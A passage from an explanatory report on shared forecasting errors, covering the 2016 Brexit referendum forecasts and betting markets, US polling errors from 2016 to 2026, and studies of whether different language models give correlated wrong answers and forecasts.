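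Some figures in the last column of the table are not probabilities that anyone stated. For the citizens, Fisher and Shorrocks used the percentage of people who expected Remain to win, with the don't-knows split evenly. For the polls, they used the percentage of recent polls with Remain ahead. Such percentages can differ greatly from stated probabilities. In the survey behind the expert figure, 87% of respondents expected Remain to win, but the average chance they gave it was 62%.

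### Experts, volunteers and bettors

Jennings and Fisher conducted that survey for the Political Studies Association, a British academic society, questioning 596 people between 24 May and 2 June (*Expert Predictions of the 2016 EU referendum*, 2016).

| Group | Respondents | Expected Remain to win | Mean chance of Leave | Remain's share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 496 | 87% | 38% | 55% | 61% |
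| Journalists | 33 | 97% | 32% | 56% | 63% |
| Pollsters | 13 | 92% | 33% | 56% | 59% |
| Others | 54 | 84% | 38% | 55% | 59% |
| Result | – | Leave won | – | 48% | 72% |

The four groups do different jobs, but their average forecasts of Remain's share were within a point of one another and 7 or 8 points above the result. All four also underestimated turnout. They forecast less than the 66% of the 2015 general election, and much less than people's answers to pollsters suggested. Hoping for a Remain victory might have led an expert to overstate its share of the vote, but that hope less easily explains a turnout forecast of 61%.

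Jennings and Fisher warned at the time that agreement between groups of experts might be a sign of "groupthink or exercises in mutual self-delusion". They also pointed out that individual experts were less sure than the 87% suggests. Half of them put the chance of Leave between 25% and 45%.

On Good Judgment Open, 1,740 people made 4,366 forecasts of the referendum. That was about eleven times the average of 156 forecasters on the site's older questions. Good Judgment Open's *Will a majority of voters in Britain's upcoming referendum elect to remain* (2016) gives the crowd's final forecast as 75% for Remain. That forecast had a Brier score of 0.56, worse than the 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

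Bookmakers' odds were similar on the eve of the vote, when William Hill's implied an 81% chance of Remain and Ladbrokes' a 76% chance, according to City A.M.'s *EU referendum*. During Jennings and Fisher's survey, the betting markets had given Leave a chance of 26% or less, while the experts gave it 38%. Both groups could read the same polls, so the polls alone can't explain the bettors' confidence.

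### The theory that voters return to the status quo

Many forecasters expected undecided voters to choose the status quo. In *Here's why pollsters and pundits got Brexit wrong* (Good Authority, 2016), Chris Hanretty, a political scientist who had published his own forecasts, blames this belief for part of the gap between close polls and confident markets.

Past referendums supported the belief. Fisher lists 21 others since 1992 in which the final polls were close. The side proposing change did worse than its final polls in 15 of them, and across all 21 it fell short by an average of 1.9 points. Fisher's model therefore added about 1.5 points to Remain's share in the polls. A month before the vote, the version by Fisher and Renwick gave Remain a 79% chance of winning.

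An adjustment of this size accounts for most of the gap between the polls in the first table (50.6%) and the models based on them (52.5%). It is too small to explain the experts' 55%, unless they applied the theory much more strongly than the record justified. Hanretty notes that Fisher and Renwick had already found that the effect was smaller in close contests.

The expectation of a swing to the status quo may also have affected the polls. In The Conversation, the political scientist John Curtice examined the final polls of eight companies, which had Remain ahead by 52% to 48% on average. Many of the companies had changed how they adjusted for turnout and undecided voters shortly before publishing. If they had kept their earlier methods, the average would have been 50–50, so at least half of the final error may have come from these late changes. A forecaster who then added a swing to the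 status quo was partly repeating the same adjustment.

Forecasters also had to decide which polls to believe. For much of the campaign, telephone polls had Remain ahead 55% to 45%, while online polls had the sides level. Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley write that commentators came out of the 2015 election preferring telephone polls. They analysed 121 referendum polls and found that telephone polls overestimated Remain by much more than online polls did. Nobody could be sure of this before the vote, and Fisher set his polling average midway between the two kinds. But Curtice remarks that people confident of a Remain victory often seemed to ignore the online polls. The experts' average forecast of 55% to 45% matched the telephone polls, which may be a coincidence.

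The status quo theory has the best evidence of these explanations, because forecasters wrote it into their models and its effect can be measured. Using it may not have been a mistake, however. Hanretty gives two possible reasons why the late swing never came. The status quo effect may be weaker than people thought, or the Leave campaign may have persuaded voters that staying meant ever closer integration, so that Remain no longer looked like the status quo.

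### Prices as evidence

Andrew Gelman and David Rothschild, who study elections and polling, suggested in Slate that the markets had become too stable because traders trusted them. People knew that British polls had failed before, and experts had told them that markets capture the wisdom of crowds. So when a new poll came out, they checked the odds, saw 25% for Leave, and accepted that figure.

Suppose the polls and other news support a 45% chance of Leave, but the market price is 25%. A trader who gives the price nine tenths of the weight and the news one tenth arrives at 27%. If everyone does this and the price moves to 27%, the next round takes it to 28.8%, and after five rounds it is only 33%. Each trader believes the price reflects what the others know, but it mostly reflects the earlier price. Users of the Estimize website caused a similar loss of information when they looked at the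 consensus before forecasting companies' earnings.

There is good evidence that people outside the betting markets relied on the odds. International Adviser reports that most fund managers who spoke at a series of investor events that year were confident of a Remain vote and usually cited the bookmakers. One who disagreed, Simon Down of Nikko AM, called this strange, given how small the betting market is. Before the vote, Leighton Vaughan Williams, who directs a betting research unit in Nottingham, told Fox News that when polls and betting markets disagree, people should trust the markets. An investor who followed this advice was copying the bettors, and in that case a pound priced for a Remain vote did not independently confirm the odds.

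It's less clear that bettors ignored the news. When a poll on 10 June gave Leave 55%, Betfair's implied chance of Remain fell to 70%, from 78% earlier that week (Fortune, 2016). *EU referendum odds* (Lusher, 2016) reports that bookmakers' implied chance of Remain then rose from 60% to as much as 82% in the week before 21 June, while the polls went from a 10-point lead for Leave to a narrow lead for Remain. Gelman and Rothschild describe the odds as steady over the final week, but in a longer post Gelman bases this on a graph of one market and an impression that the others looked similar. Commenters on that post mention high fees in one of the markets as another reason for slow prices.

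Gelman and Rothschild also suspect that the odds made pollsters doubt their own figures. The late adjustments Curtice describes would fit this, but pollsters who had been wrong in 2015 had other reasons to adjust.

### Wealthy bettors and London traders

A popular explanation after the vote was that the odds reflected the opinions of people with money, many of them in London, where support for Remain was strong. Bookmakers supplied most of the evidence. A head of trading at Betfred told Lusher about "lots of fivers" on Leave, followed by somebody from the City, London's financial district, who wanted to put £10,000 on Remain. SBC News (2016) reported that a woman from central London had staked £100,000 on Remain, her first ever bet. William Hill took 66% of its money on Remain but 69% of its bets on Leave, so its average Remain bet was about four times as large as its average Leave bet. At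 Ladbrokes, the average Remain bet was about six times as large.

A bookmaker who wants to avoid a loss whichever side wins has to set odds that match the stakes. If £76 of every £100 is on Remain, the odds that balance the book imply a 76% chance of Remain. The share of Ladbrokes' money on Remain, about three quarters, therefore mostly reflects the odds and does not show who was betting. The odds could also explain the difference in bet sizes. At 1/4, somebody who wanted to win £100 on Remain had to stake £400, while at 3/1 the same winnings from Leave required a stake of only £33. People of equal means who wanted to win equal amounts would have placed bets twelve times as large on Remain as on Leave.

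The stories about individual bettors are mixed. An earlier SBC News report describes a man from Leeds who staked £60,000 on Remain, while the first-time bettor who put £10,000 on Leave lived in Kingston-upon-Thames, on the edge of London. Before the vote, Matthew Shaddick, who ran political betting at Ladbrokes, thought that Remain's odds were too short and that wishful thinking by affluent people might be why. He repeated the suggestion after the result in The Independent's *EU Referendum* (2016), but said he saw no sign of market manipulation.

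Good Judgment Open is perhaps the best check on the influence of large bets, because wealth gives nobody extra influence there. Its crowd gave Remain a 75% chance, almost the same as the bookmakers' average of 76.7%. Its members could have been following the odds, and they may have had the same sort of friends as the bettors, but a forecast of about 75% didn't require large stakes. Even the representative samples of voters leaned towards expecting Remain, though much less strongly.

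### Referendum night

Price movements on the night of the count are more informative than the odds before the vote, because the results were public as they came in and anyone could work out what they implied. Britain counted its votes in 382 areas, which declared at different times over several hours. Hanretty had published an expected result for nearly all of them two weeks earlier. In Newcastle, for example, forecasters had expected a comfortable majority for Remain, but Remain won just 50.7%.

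Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets*, built a model that updates the national forecast by comparing each declared result with the expected one. If Leave beats its expected share in one area, the cause may be local, but if it does so in a dozen, the forecasts probably share an error and Leave will probably beat them in the areas still counting. Correlated errors don't cancel out in an average, but they are easy to detect once a few results are in.

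| Event | Time on 24 June |
|---|---|
| Model gives Leave a 95% chance | 1:24 to 1:44 am, after 12 to 15 results |
| Model gives Leave a 99% chance | 1:45 to 2:03 am, after 18 to 33 results |
| Betfair's price implies a 99% chance | 4:21 am |
| BBC projects a Leave victory | 4:40 am |

On average, Betfair's price lagged Auld and Linton's model by 113 minutes and the pound lagged it by 185 minutes. Someone who sold pounds at around 4 am and hedged the position on Betfair could have made up to 7% in about two hours. They conclude that traders and gamblers "simply could not believe" what was happening.

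They built the model after the event, so they could have chosen settings that gave a fast answer. To guard against this, they assumed a national uncertainty of 5 points, nearly twice the typical error of general election polls, and also tried other values. Even when they set the correlation between areas to the lowest value they considered plausible, the model reached 99% about an hour and a half before Betfair did.

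The model and the betting market also started from different chances of a Leave win. Auld and Linton set Leave's expected share at 48.4%, with an uncertainty of 5 points, which implies a chance of roughly 37%. According to the University of Cambridge, the odds against Leave were 10 to 1 when voting ended, which implies a chance of about 9%. A trader who began at 9% should have needed more evidence than the model did, but a rough calculation suggests that the results that took the model from 37% to 95% should have taken this trader to about 76%, and that the trader should have reached about 94% by 2:03 am. Betfair's price didn't swing to Leave until around 3 am, so the delay was due partly to the low starting point and partly to slow updating.

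Prices show when traders changed their minds but not why, so they cannot establish that disbelief caused the delay. Wu, Wheatley and Sornette found a similar delay in the pound using a different model. They attributed it to the novelty of the event, confirmation bias and herding, but could not observe any of these directly. Inattention is a less likely explanation for that night, when people matched £51 million of bets on Betfair in seven hours and there were more than 88,000 trades in the currency futures.

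### What one referendum can establish

In Decision Science News' *Prediction markets have to occasionally "get it wrong" to be calibrated*, the psychologist Dan Goldstein defends the markets by pointing out that an event with a 25% chance happens one time in four. Gelman replies that we shouldn't assume the odds were right just because a single forecast is hard to judge.

The result is only weak evidence about what the proper forecast for Leave had been. Suppose someone thought 25% and 45% equally likely to be the right figure. A Leave victory is 1.8 times as probable under the higher figure, so their confidence in 45% should rise from 50% to 64%. Good Judgment Open's members didn't make even that modest change. When the site's *What did you learn from the outcome of Britain's referendum* (2016) asked them what the true probability of Remain had been, the crowd answered 80%.

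A market's long-run record doesn't settle the question either, because a market can be well calibrated overall and still have a blind spot about a rare kind of event. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports that prices on Hypermind, one of the markets that Fisher and Shorrocks used, differed from actual frequencies by about one percentage point on average. The company's report covers 1,141 markets. If ten of those had been referendums, each with a price 20 points too high, they would have added less than 0.2 points to that average.

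The vote share shows that the forecasters shared a large error, but not that they could have avoided it. An unforeseeable late shift in voters' opinions would also have put every forecast on the same side of the result. Calling the error a blind spot requires showing that evidence available at the time supported a different forecast.

Three of the eleven final-week polls that Auld and Linton list had Leave ahead, and the online polls had been close for months. Polls also had a poor record in referendums. In five of the ten earlier British referendums with polls, the result fell outside the range of all the polls from the final month. Fisher's model allowed for such errors with an interval of 42% to 62% for Remain, and it gave Leave a 36% chance. On this evidence, it was reasonable to make Remain a slight favourite, but forecasters who gave Leave a chance of 25% or less were too confident.

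The elections before and after the referendum suggest that one-sided errors are common. In 2015, according to Fisher's figures, twelve academic models predicted between 245 and 296 seats for the Conservatives, who won 331. In 2017 the error went the other way. Fisher, Shorrocks and Kenny (2019) recall in *How did the election forecasts do in 2017?* that most forecasts pointed to a larger Conservative majority, but the party lost its majority. A forecaster who added a few points to the Conservatives because of the 2015 error would have done even worse in 2017.

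## The 2016 US presidential election

On 8 November 2016, Donald Trump won the US presidency, although several prominent forecasts had put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at about 90%. Clinton won the popular vote by 2.1 percentage points, but the Electoral College decides the presidency. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who finishes first. Trump won 306 of the 538 electoral votes. Polls had shown Clinton ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Trump won the three states by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

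The polls, the models that turned them into probabilities, and the commentators who interpreted both were wrong in different ways, and critics afterwards blamed all three.

### What the polls got wrong

Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues reviewed the polls in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. They measured errors in the margin, one candidate's share minus the other's. National polls missed the margin by 2.2 points on average, half the average miss since 1936. On average, the 423 state polls missed by 5.1 points, more than in any of the previous four elections, and were 3.0 points too favourable to Clinton.

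| State | Average error on the margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 6.5 towards Clinton |
| Ohio | 5.2 towards Clinton |
| Minnesota, North Carolina, Pennsylvania | 4 to 5 towards Clinton |
| Michigan, New Hampshire | 3.5 towards Clinton |
| Virginia | Close to zero |
| Colorado, Nevada | Towards Trump |

Wisconsin polls from the final two weeks had Clinton ahead by 2 to 12 points, but she lost the state by 0.7 points. No average of those polls, however weighted, could have shown Trump winning.

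One cause was that many state pollsters made the same mistake of not weighting their results by education. People with degrees answer surveys more readily than people without them, and pollsters can correct for this by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. National pollsters were nearly twice as likely to weight by education. They also tended to have more money. A poll with live telephone interviewers cost close to $100,000, while the automated or online polls common in the states might cost $5,000 to $15,000.

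Suppose 40% of a state's voters have college degrees, but 50% of a poll's respondents do. If Clinton leads by 20 points among graduates and trails by 16 among everyone else, she is behind by 1.6 points in the state but ahead by 2 in the poll.

Not adjusting for education had done little harm in 2012, when the most and the least educated voters both favoured Barack Obama. A poll with too many highly educated voters and too few of the least educated could still be about right. In 2016, support for Clinton rose steadily with education, so the same method produced a large error. Pollsters who judged the method by its recent record would have had little reason to change it before the election.

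Some of the error probably came from voters who decided late, rather than from a shared blind spot. About 13% of Wisconsin's voters chose their candidate in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points. Pollsters who finished interviewing a week before the election could not have recorded those choices. If the polls in effect split these voters evenly, that alone would have overstated Clinton's margin by almost 4 points, more than half of the polling error in the state. The same calculation for Pennsylvania gives about 2 points.

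Kennedy and colleagues found little support for the popular theory that Trump's supporters had been too embarrassed to tell interviewers their choice. In battleground states, polls with live interviewers underestimated Trump by 1.6 points, while online polls, which people answered without speaking to an interviewer, underestimated him by 3.2 points. Republican Senate candidates also beat the live telephone polls by about as much as Trump did.

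Trafalgar Group, a Republican-affiliated firm, believed the theory and did well anyway. It asked people how they and their neighbours would vote, and it sampled registered voters who had not voted for years. It was the only pollster to project Trump victories in both Pennsylvania and Michigan, Kennedy and colleagues report, but it overestimated his support in all six battleground states that it polled. Most other pollsters underestimated his support, so including Trafalgar's polls in an average helped offset their errors, even in states where Trafalgar was no more accurate than the rest.

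### How much error polls of one election share

A single election gives only a rough idea of how far polls err together. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. Because most elections had several polls, they could estimate how much of the error was shared by all the polls of an election and how much varied from poll to poll. They measured error in a candidate's share of the two-party vote, where an error of 1 point is an error of 2 points on the margin.

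The shared error averaged about 2 points of vote share, though it was smaller in presidential races. The table's first two columns of figures come from the study. The other two are rough calculations from those figures, assuming that shared errors are normally distributed.

| Office | Typical error of one poll | Average shared error | Error correlation | Limit on effective number of polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
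| Senator | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| President, by state | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 2.8 |

(For a normal distribution, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average absolute error. The correlation is the variance of the shared error divided by the total variance.)

On these figures, twenty polls of a Senate race give about as much information as two independent polls of the same quality. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because polling firms have trouble reaching the same groups, use similar questions to decide who is likely to vote, and correct for missing respondents in similar ways. If an unexpected group turns out in large numbers, nearly all the polls will be wrong in the same direction.

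When a state's polls for governor overstated one party's support, its polls for senator also tended to overstate it, with correlations between offices of 0.39 to 0.50. But across all the years the errors centred on zero, so forecasters could not have corrected them by subtracting a consistent bias toward either party.

### Forecasts from 71% to over 99% on the same polls

FiveThirtyEight, the forecasting website founded by Nate Silver, gave Clinton a 71% chance of winning. *The New York Times* gave her 85% on the day before the election. Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who had forecast elections for years, gave her more than 99%. All three used nearly the same polls, and Wang noted afterwards that his estimate of Clinton's margin was very similar to FiveThirtyEight's.

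The main difference was in how much shared error each forecaster allowed for. With dozens of polls, the errors that differ from poll to poll largely cancel, so what matters is the lead and the error that remains. If that error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s points, the chance that a lead of L points will hold is Φ(L/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a lead of 2 points:

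| Standard deviation of shared error (points) | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 6 | 63% |

In December 2016, Wang attributed his mistake to underestimating shared error. On the eve of the election, he had allowed less than 1 point for it, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty was about 4 points. He took the blame for setting the number too low when he built the model in July, and said it had seemed like a minor parameter at the time. The model had used 3 points earlier in the campaign and then reduced the figure as the election approached, which steadily raised Clinton's chance of winning.

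Such a model's forecasts reasonably become more certain as the election nears, because voters have less time to change their minds. But the passage of time doesn't correct polls that sample the wrong people. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls taken a week before an election were hardly more accurate than polls taken a month before.

Shared error matters even more when a candidate needs several states at once. Suppose a candidate trails by 2 points in each of three states and must win them all. If the error in each state has a standard deviation of 4 points, the candidate has a 31% chance of winning each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of winning all three is about 3%. If the states share the same error, that chance is 31%, because the candidate wins either all three or none.

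In earlier presidential races, the shared error averaged 1.2 points of vote share, or 2.4 points on the margin. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points and gives a candidate who leads by 2 points a 75% chance of winning. Forecasters could also have used the average error of all state polls in each of the four previous presidential elections. Kennedy and colleagues put those errors at 1.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 2.3 points, in varying directions, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points and a 90% chance. However, four elections are very few for such an estimate, and a national average hides regional errors like the one in the Upper Midwest. Forecasts between 75% and 90% were therefore defensible for a 2-point lead, but a forecast of 99% was not.

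Trump's victory is strong evidence against only the most extreme forecasts. It was 29 times as probable under a forecast of 71% for Clinton as under one of 99%, but only about twice as probable as under one of 85%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the 99% forecast scored 0.98 and the 71% forecast scored 0.50. Had Clinton won, the 99% forecast would have scored better by only 0.08.

### Journalists as a crowd

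Kennedy and colleagues write that the forecasts "helped crystalize the belief that Clinton was a shoo-in". Silver put more of the blame on the press. In a March 2017 essay, he argued that political journalists had failed to meet Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd.

On diversity, he pointed out that 92% of American journalists had degrees and that only 7% called themselves Republicans in a 2013 survey, compared with 28% who called themselves Democrats (many of the rest were independents). Two of the 59 major newspapers that endorsed either Clinton or Trump chose Trump. On independence, he described reporters who gather at the same debates and conventions and follow one another on Twitter, so they may be repeating one or two opinions that look like many. On decentralisation, he noted that local newspapers had shrunk and that political reporting had become concentrated in Washington and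 New York.

Some of the evidence for the argument predates the election. Newsrooms already fit Silver's description, and his own forecast had given Trump a much better chance than most others did. Journalists could also have seen how close the race was from the final state averages at RealClearPolitics, a website that collects polls. According to Kennedy and colleagues, those averages had Clinton winning by 272 electoral votes to 266, so one more state would have made Trump president.

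Silver had evidence about who journalists were and how they worked, but he had no systematic record of the probabilities they gave. Without one, nobody can tell how correlated their errors were or whether a more varied press would have made smaller ones. Much the same newsrooms had covered the 2012 election, when the favourite won. If about 39,000 Trump voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had chosen Clinton instead, she would have become president even though the press was just as uniform, and probably few people would have asked why journalists had failed.

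Another, simpler explanation is that journalists had seen the same misleading numbers as everyone else. Trump's victory shocked even his own pollsters, who had plenty of Republican colleagues. Kennedy and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that the media discussed widely on the eve of the election, all of which pointed to Clinton: early voting in Florida and North Carolina, the forecasts, and the polls in the Upper Midwest. A journalist who compared the forecasts with the Midwestern polls would have found that they agreed, but this added very little evidence because the forecasters had used those polls.

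Silver may still be right that a press with more reporters in Wisconsin or Michigan would have asked harder questions about Clinton's narrow leads there. People in Trump's own campaign were surprised by his win, which suggests that political variety alone would not have been enough.

### What combining six methods gained

The accuracy lost to shared error is easier to measure for forecasts of the popular vote. PollyVote averages six kinds of forecast: polls, prediction markets, expert judgment, citizen forecasts, econometric models (which rely on measures such as economic growth) and index models (which score the candidates on a list of factors). *The 2016 PollyVote Popular Vote Forecast* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) compared PollyVote's errors over the last 100 days of the 2016 campaign with those in the six elections from 1992 to 2012.

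| | 1992 to 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the six methods (points) | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Error of the combined forecast (points) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Reduction from combining | 44% | 17% |

Combining the forecasts removed nearly half of the average method's error in the earlier elections, but only about a sixth in 2016, because five of the six methods overestimated Clinton's share of the vote.

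Of the six methods, only the econometric models, which had the second-worst record before 2016, underestimated Clinton, by 1.5 points. Essentially all of the combined forecast's gain over the average method in 2016 came from this error in the opposite direction. If the econometric models had overestimated her by the same amount, the combined forecast would have been no better than the average method, as happened with the seven forecasts of the Brexit vote.

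Citizen forecasts had the best record before 2016 and did best again that year. Polls and econometric models did considerably better than before, and prediction markets did worse. Graefe and colleagues point out that such swings make it difficult to predict which method will do best, which is a fair argument for combining forecasts even in a year when combining gains little. The combined forecast correctly predicted that Clinton would win the popular vote, but it did not cover the Electoral College, where the more serious errors occurred.

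### Shared polling errors from 2018 to 2026

Polls have erred together again since 2016, but not always in the same direction.

| Election | Average error on the margin (points) | Party the polls favoured | Average absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 | Democrats | 5.2 |
| 2018 | 0.1 | Democrats | – |
| 2020 | 4.6 | Democrats | 5.3 |
| 2022 | 0.6 | Republicans | – |
| 2024 | 2.7 | Democrats | 3.3 |
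| 2026 | 3.5 | Republicans | – |

The figures up to 2024 come from AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) and cover polls for several offices. The 2026 figure comes from Morris's *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026), which compared results with polling averages instead of individual polls, so this figure is only roughly comparable to the earlier ones.

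By 2020, most pollsters had corrected the best-known fault of the 2016 polls, which was failing to adjust samples for education. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022) found in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* that, of 317 late state polls that reported how they had adjusted their samples, 92% adjusted for education. Yet state polls overstated Joe Biden's margin by 4.3 points on average, a larger error than in 2016. Telephone and online polls both leaned towards the Democrats, as did polls that used different sampling methods.

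Clinton and colleagues concluded that the available data were not enough to identify the cause. They thought it plausible that Trump's keenest supporters, who had heard him call polls fake, were the least willing to answer them. Weighting by party, which counts each Republican more heavily when a poll has too few, would not fix that. If the Republicans who answer are less loyal to Trump than those who refuse, the result will still be too favourable to Biden.

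In 2024, the polls were more accurate and agreed closely with one another. Some observers suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust their results to match their competitors'. AAPOR tested for herding and found no evidence of it. It attributed the narrow spread to more pollsters using political information, such as how people had voted in 2020, to choose or weight their samples.

The errors that remained were mostly in one direction. The average error in the table was 60% of the average absolute error in 2016, 87% in 2020 and 82% in 2024. It would be 100% if every poll in a year erred towards the same party. In a comment on *Survey Statistics*, a post on Gelman's blog, a co-author of newer research on 6,375 Senate polls from 1990 to 2022 describes a similar trend towards "smaller but more uniform errors".

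Before the midterm elections of November 2026, many people expected the polls to underestimate Republicans again. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats*, called this the factor that everyone was worried about. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, a Pew Research Center analysis, concludes that polls instead generally understated the Democrats' advantage, though they had the direction of the election right. In Pew's first count, which used incomplete results, Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 races for senator and governor, and by about 4 points on average, according to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026). Morris, using later results, found that Democrats had beaten their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races.

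Some pollsters avoided most of the error. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters in six close Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.1 points for *The New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 points for Emerson. Every error of more than 5 points underestimated the Democrats.

Neal Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggests that weighting by party or past vote, a remedy for earlier errors, may have contributed to the midterm miss. He cites a Pew finding that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 used such weighting. Before the midterms, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting had described in *Total Recall Bias* one way it could go wrong. Suppose half of the people in a sample voted for Trump in 2024, but only 47% say they did. A pollster who weights that 47% up to 50% ends up with too many Trump voters,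 because the ones who deny it are still in the sample. Nuttycombe and colleagues estimated the effect at 1 to 2 points, which would explain only part of the miss.

Morris mostly blames pollsters' models of who is likely to vote, especially those that relied heavily on whether people had voted before. In Morris's own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. This is decent evidence that at least one pollster reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote. Other pollsters' samples may not have been as good, and Pew considered it too early to settle on a cause.

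A forecaster who corrected the polls for each election by the last presidential year's error would have done better in presidential years and worse in midterms. The error would have fallen from 4.6 points to 1.5 in 2020 and from 2.7 to 1.9 in 2024. It would have risen from 0.1 to 3.0 in 2018, from 0.6 to 5.2 in 2022 and from 3.5 to 6.2 in 2026. Perhaps polls underestimate Republicans only when Trump is on the ballot, but only three elections support that rule.

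Forecasters can estimate the size of the shared error with more confidence than its direction. The six errors in the table have a root mean square of 2.9 points. With that much uncertainty, a candidate who leads by 2 points has about a 75% chance of winning.

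## Do different language models make the same forecasting errors?

Polls of the same election tend to err together because pollsters miss the same people and use similar methods. Language models have at least as much in common, since their developers train them on overlapping collections of text, largely from the internet, and then tune them in similar ways. Someone who asks three companies' models for a forecast may therefore get nearly the same answer from each.

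The clearest evidence that language models share errors comes from questions that don't involve forecasting. Shared errors are harder to test for in forecasts, because the usual measure can be high even when forecasters share no mistakes.

### Exam questions and estimates

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made one of the largest comparisons of models' errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards, one with answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and another, Helm, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two good models often agree simply because both are right.

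When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

More accurate models agreed more in their errors. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% of the time if each is one standard deviation less accurate. The questions may explain part of this trend. Those that the best models still get wrong probably include many with a very tempting wrong option and some with a mistaken answer key. If two models both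 give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, the comparison counts it as a shared error.

Models from different companies can give the same wrong answers, sometimes suspiciously often. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

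*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement in a specialised field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Numerical estimates are closer to forecasts, because their errors have a size and a direction. The 15 small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested all overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million. Guessing towards the middle may be sensible when a quantity is uncertain, and this alone makes errors correlate. After the researchers removed that tendency, the correlation between different models' average errors on each question fell from 0.83 to between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how they treated extreme values. Most of the agreement therefore came from something more specific to each question.

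Asking one model to play many roles doesn't seem to make its forecasts much more varied. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a model forecast economic variables while posing as many different people. The middle half of its forecasts usually fell within 0.001 percentage points of one another, while the middle half of human forecasts spanned at least 0.17 points. The model's average errors were often about the same size as the human panel's, so its near-unanimity didn't indicate greater accuracy.

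### Open-ended answers

Forecasters also have to think of an outcome before they can give it a probability, and models may all generate the same outcomes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertising copy for phone cases.

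Two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar because they share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, which the earlier paper had treated as a sign of convergence. But pairs in the original data exceeded that level two or three times as often, so a shared topic explains only part of the similarity.

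They also criticised the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. In their own sample, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

Neither team collected answers from people, but Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett (2025) that did. It found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. This is only indirect evidence about forecasting errors, because creative tasks have no correct answers. If models asked what could derail a peace deal all listed the same dangers and omitted the same ones, that would matter for forecasting, but these studies didn't test for it.

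### Three models on 568 forecasting questions

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, directly tested the forecasts of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for the same 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question's title and background but could not search for news.

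| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average lean towards "yes" (percentage points) | 11.8 | 7.1 | 14.0 | – |

Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three models with that average correlation are equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. (Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the limit as the number of such models grows.) Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

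The models might have seen some of the answers in their training text. To check this, Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% confident. The average correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, almost unchanged. The filter is crude because it also removes questions that were merely easy, which makes the models look worse than they are.

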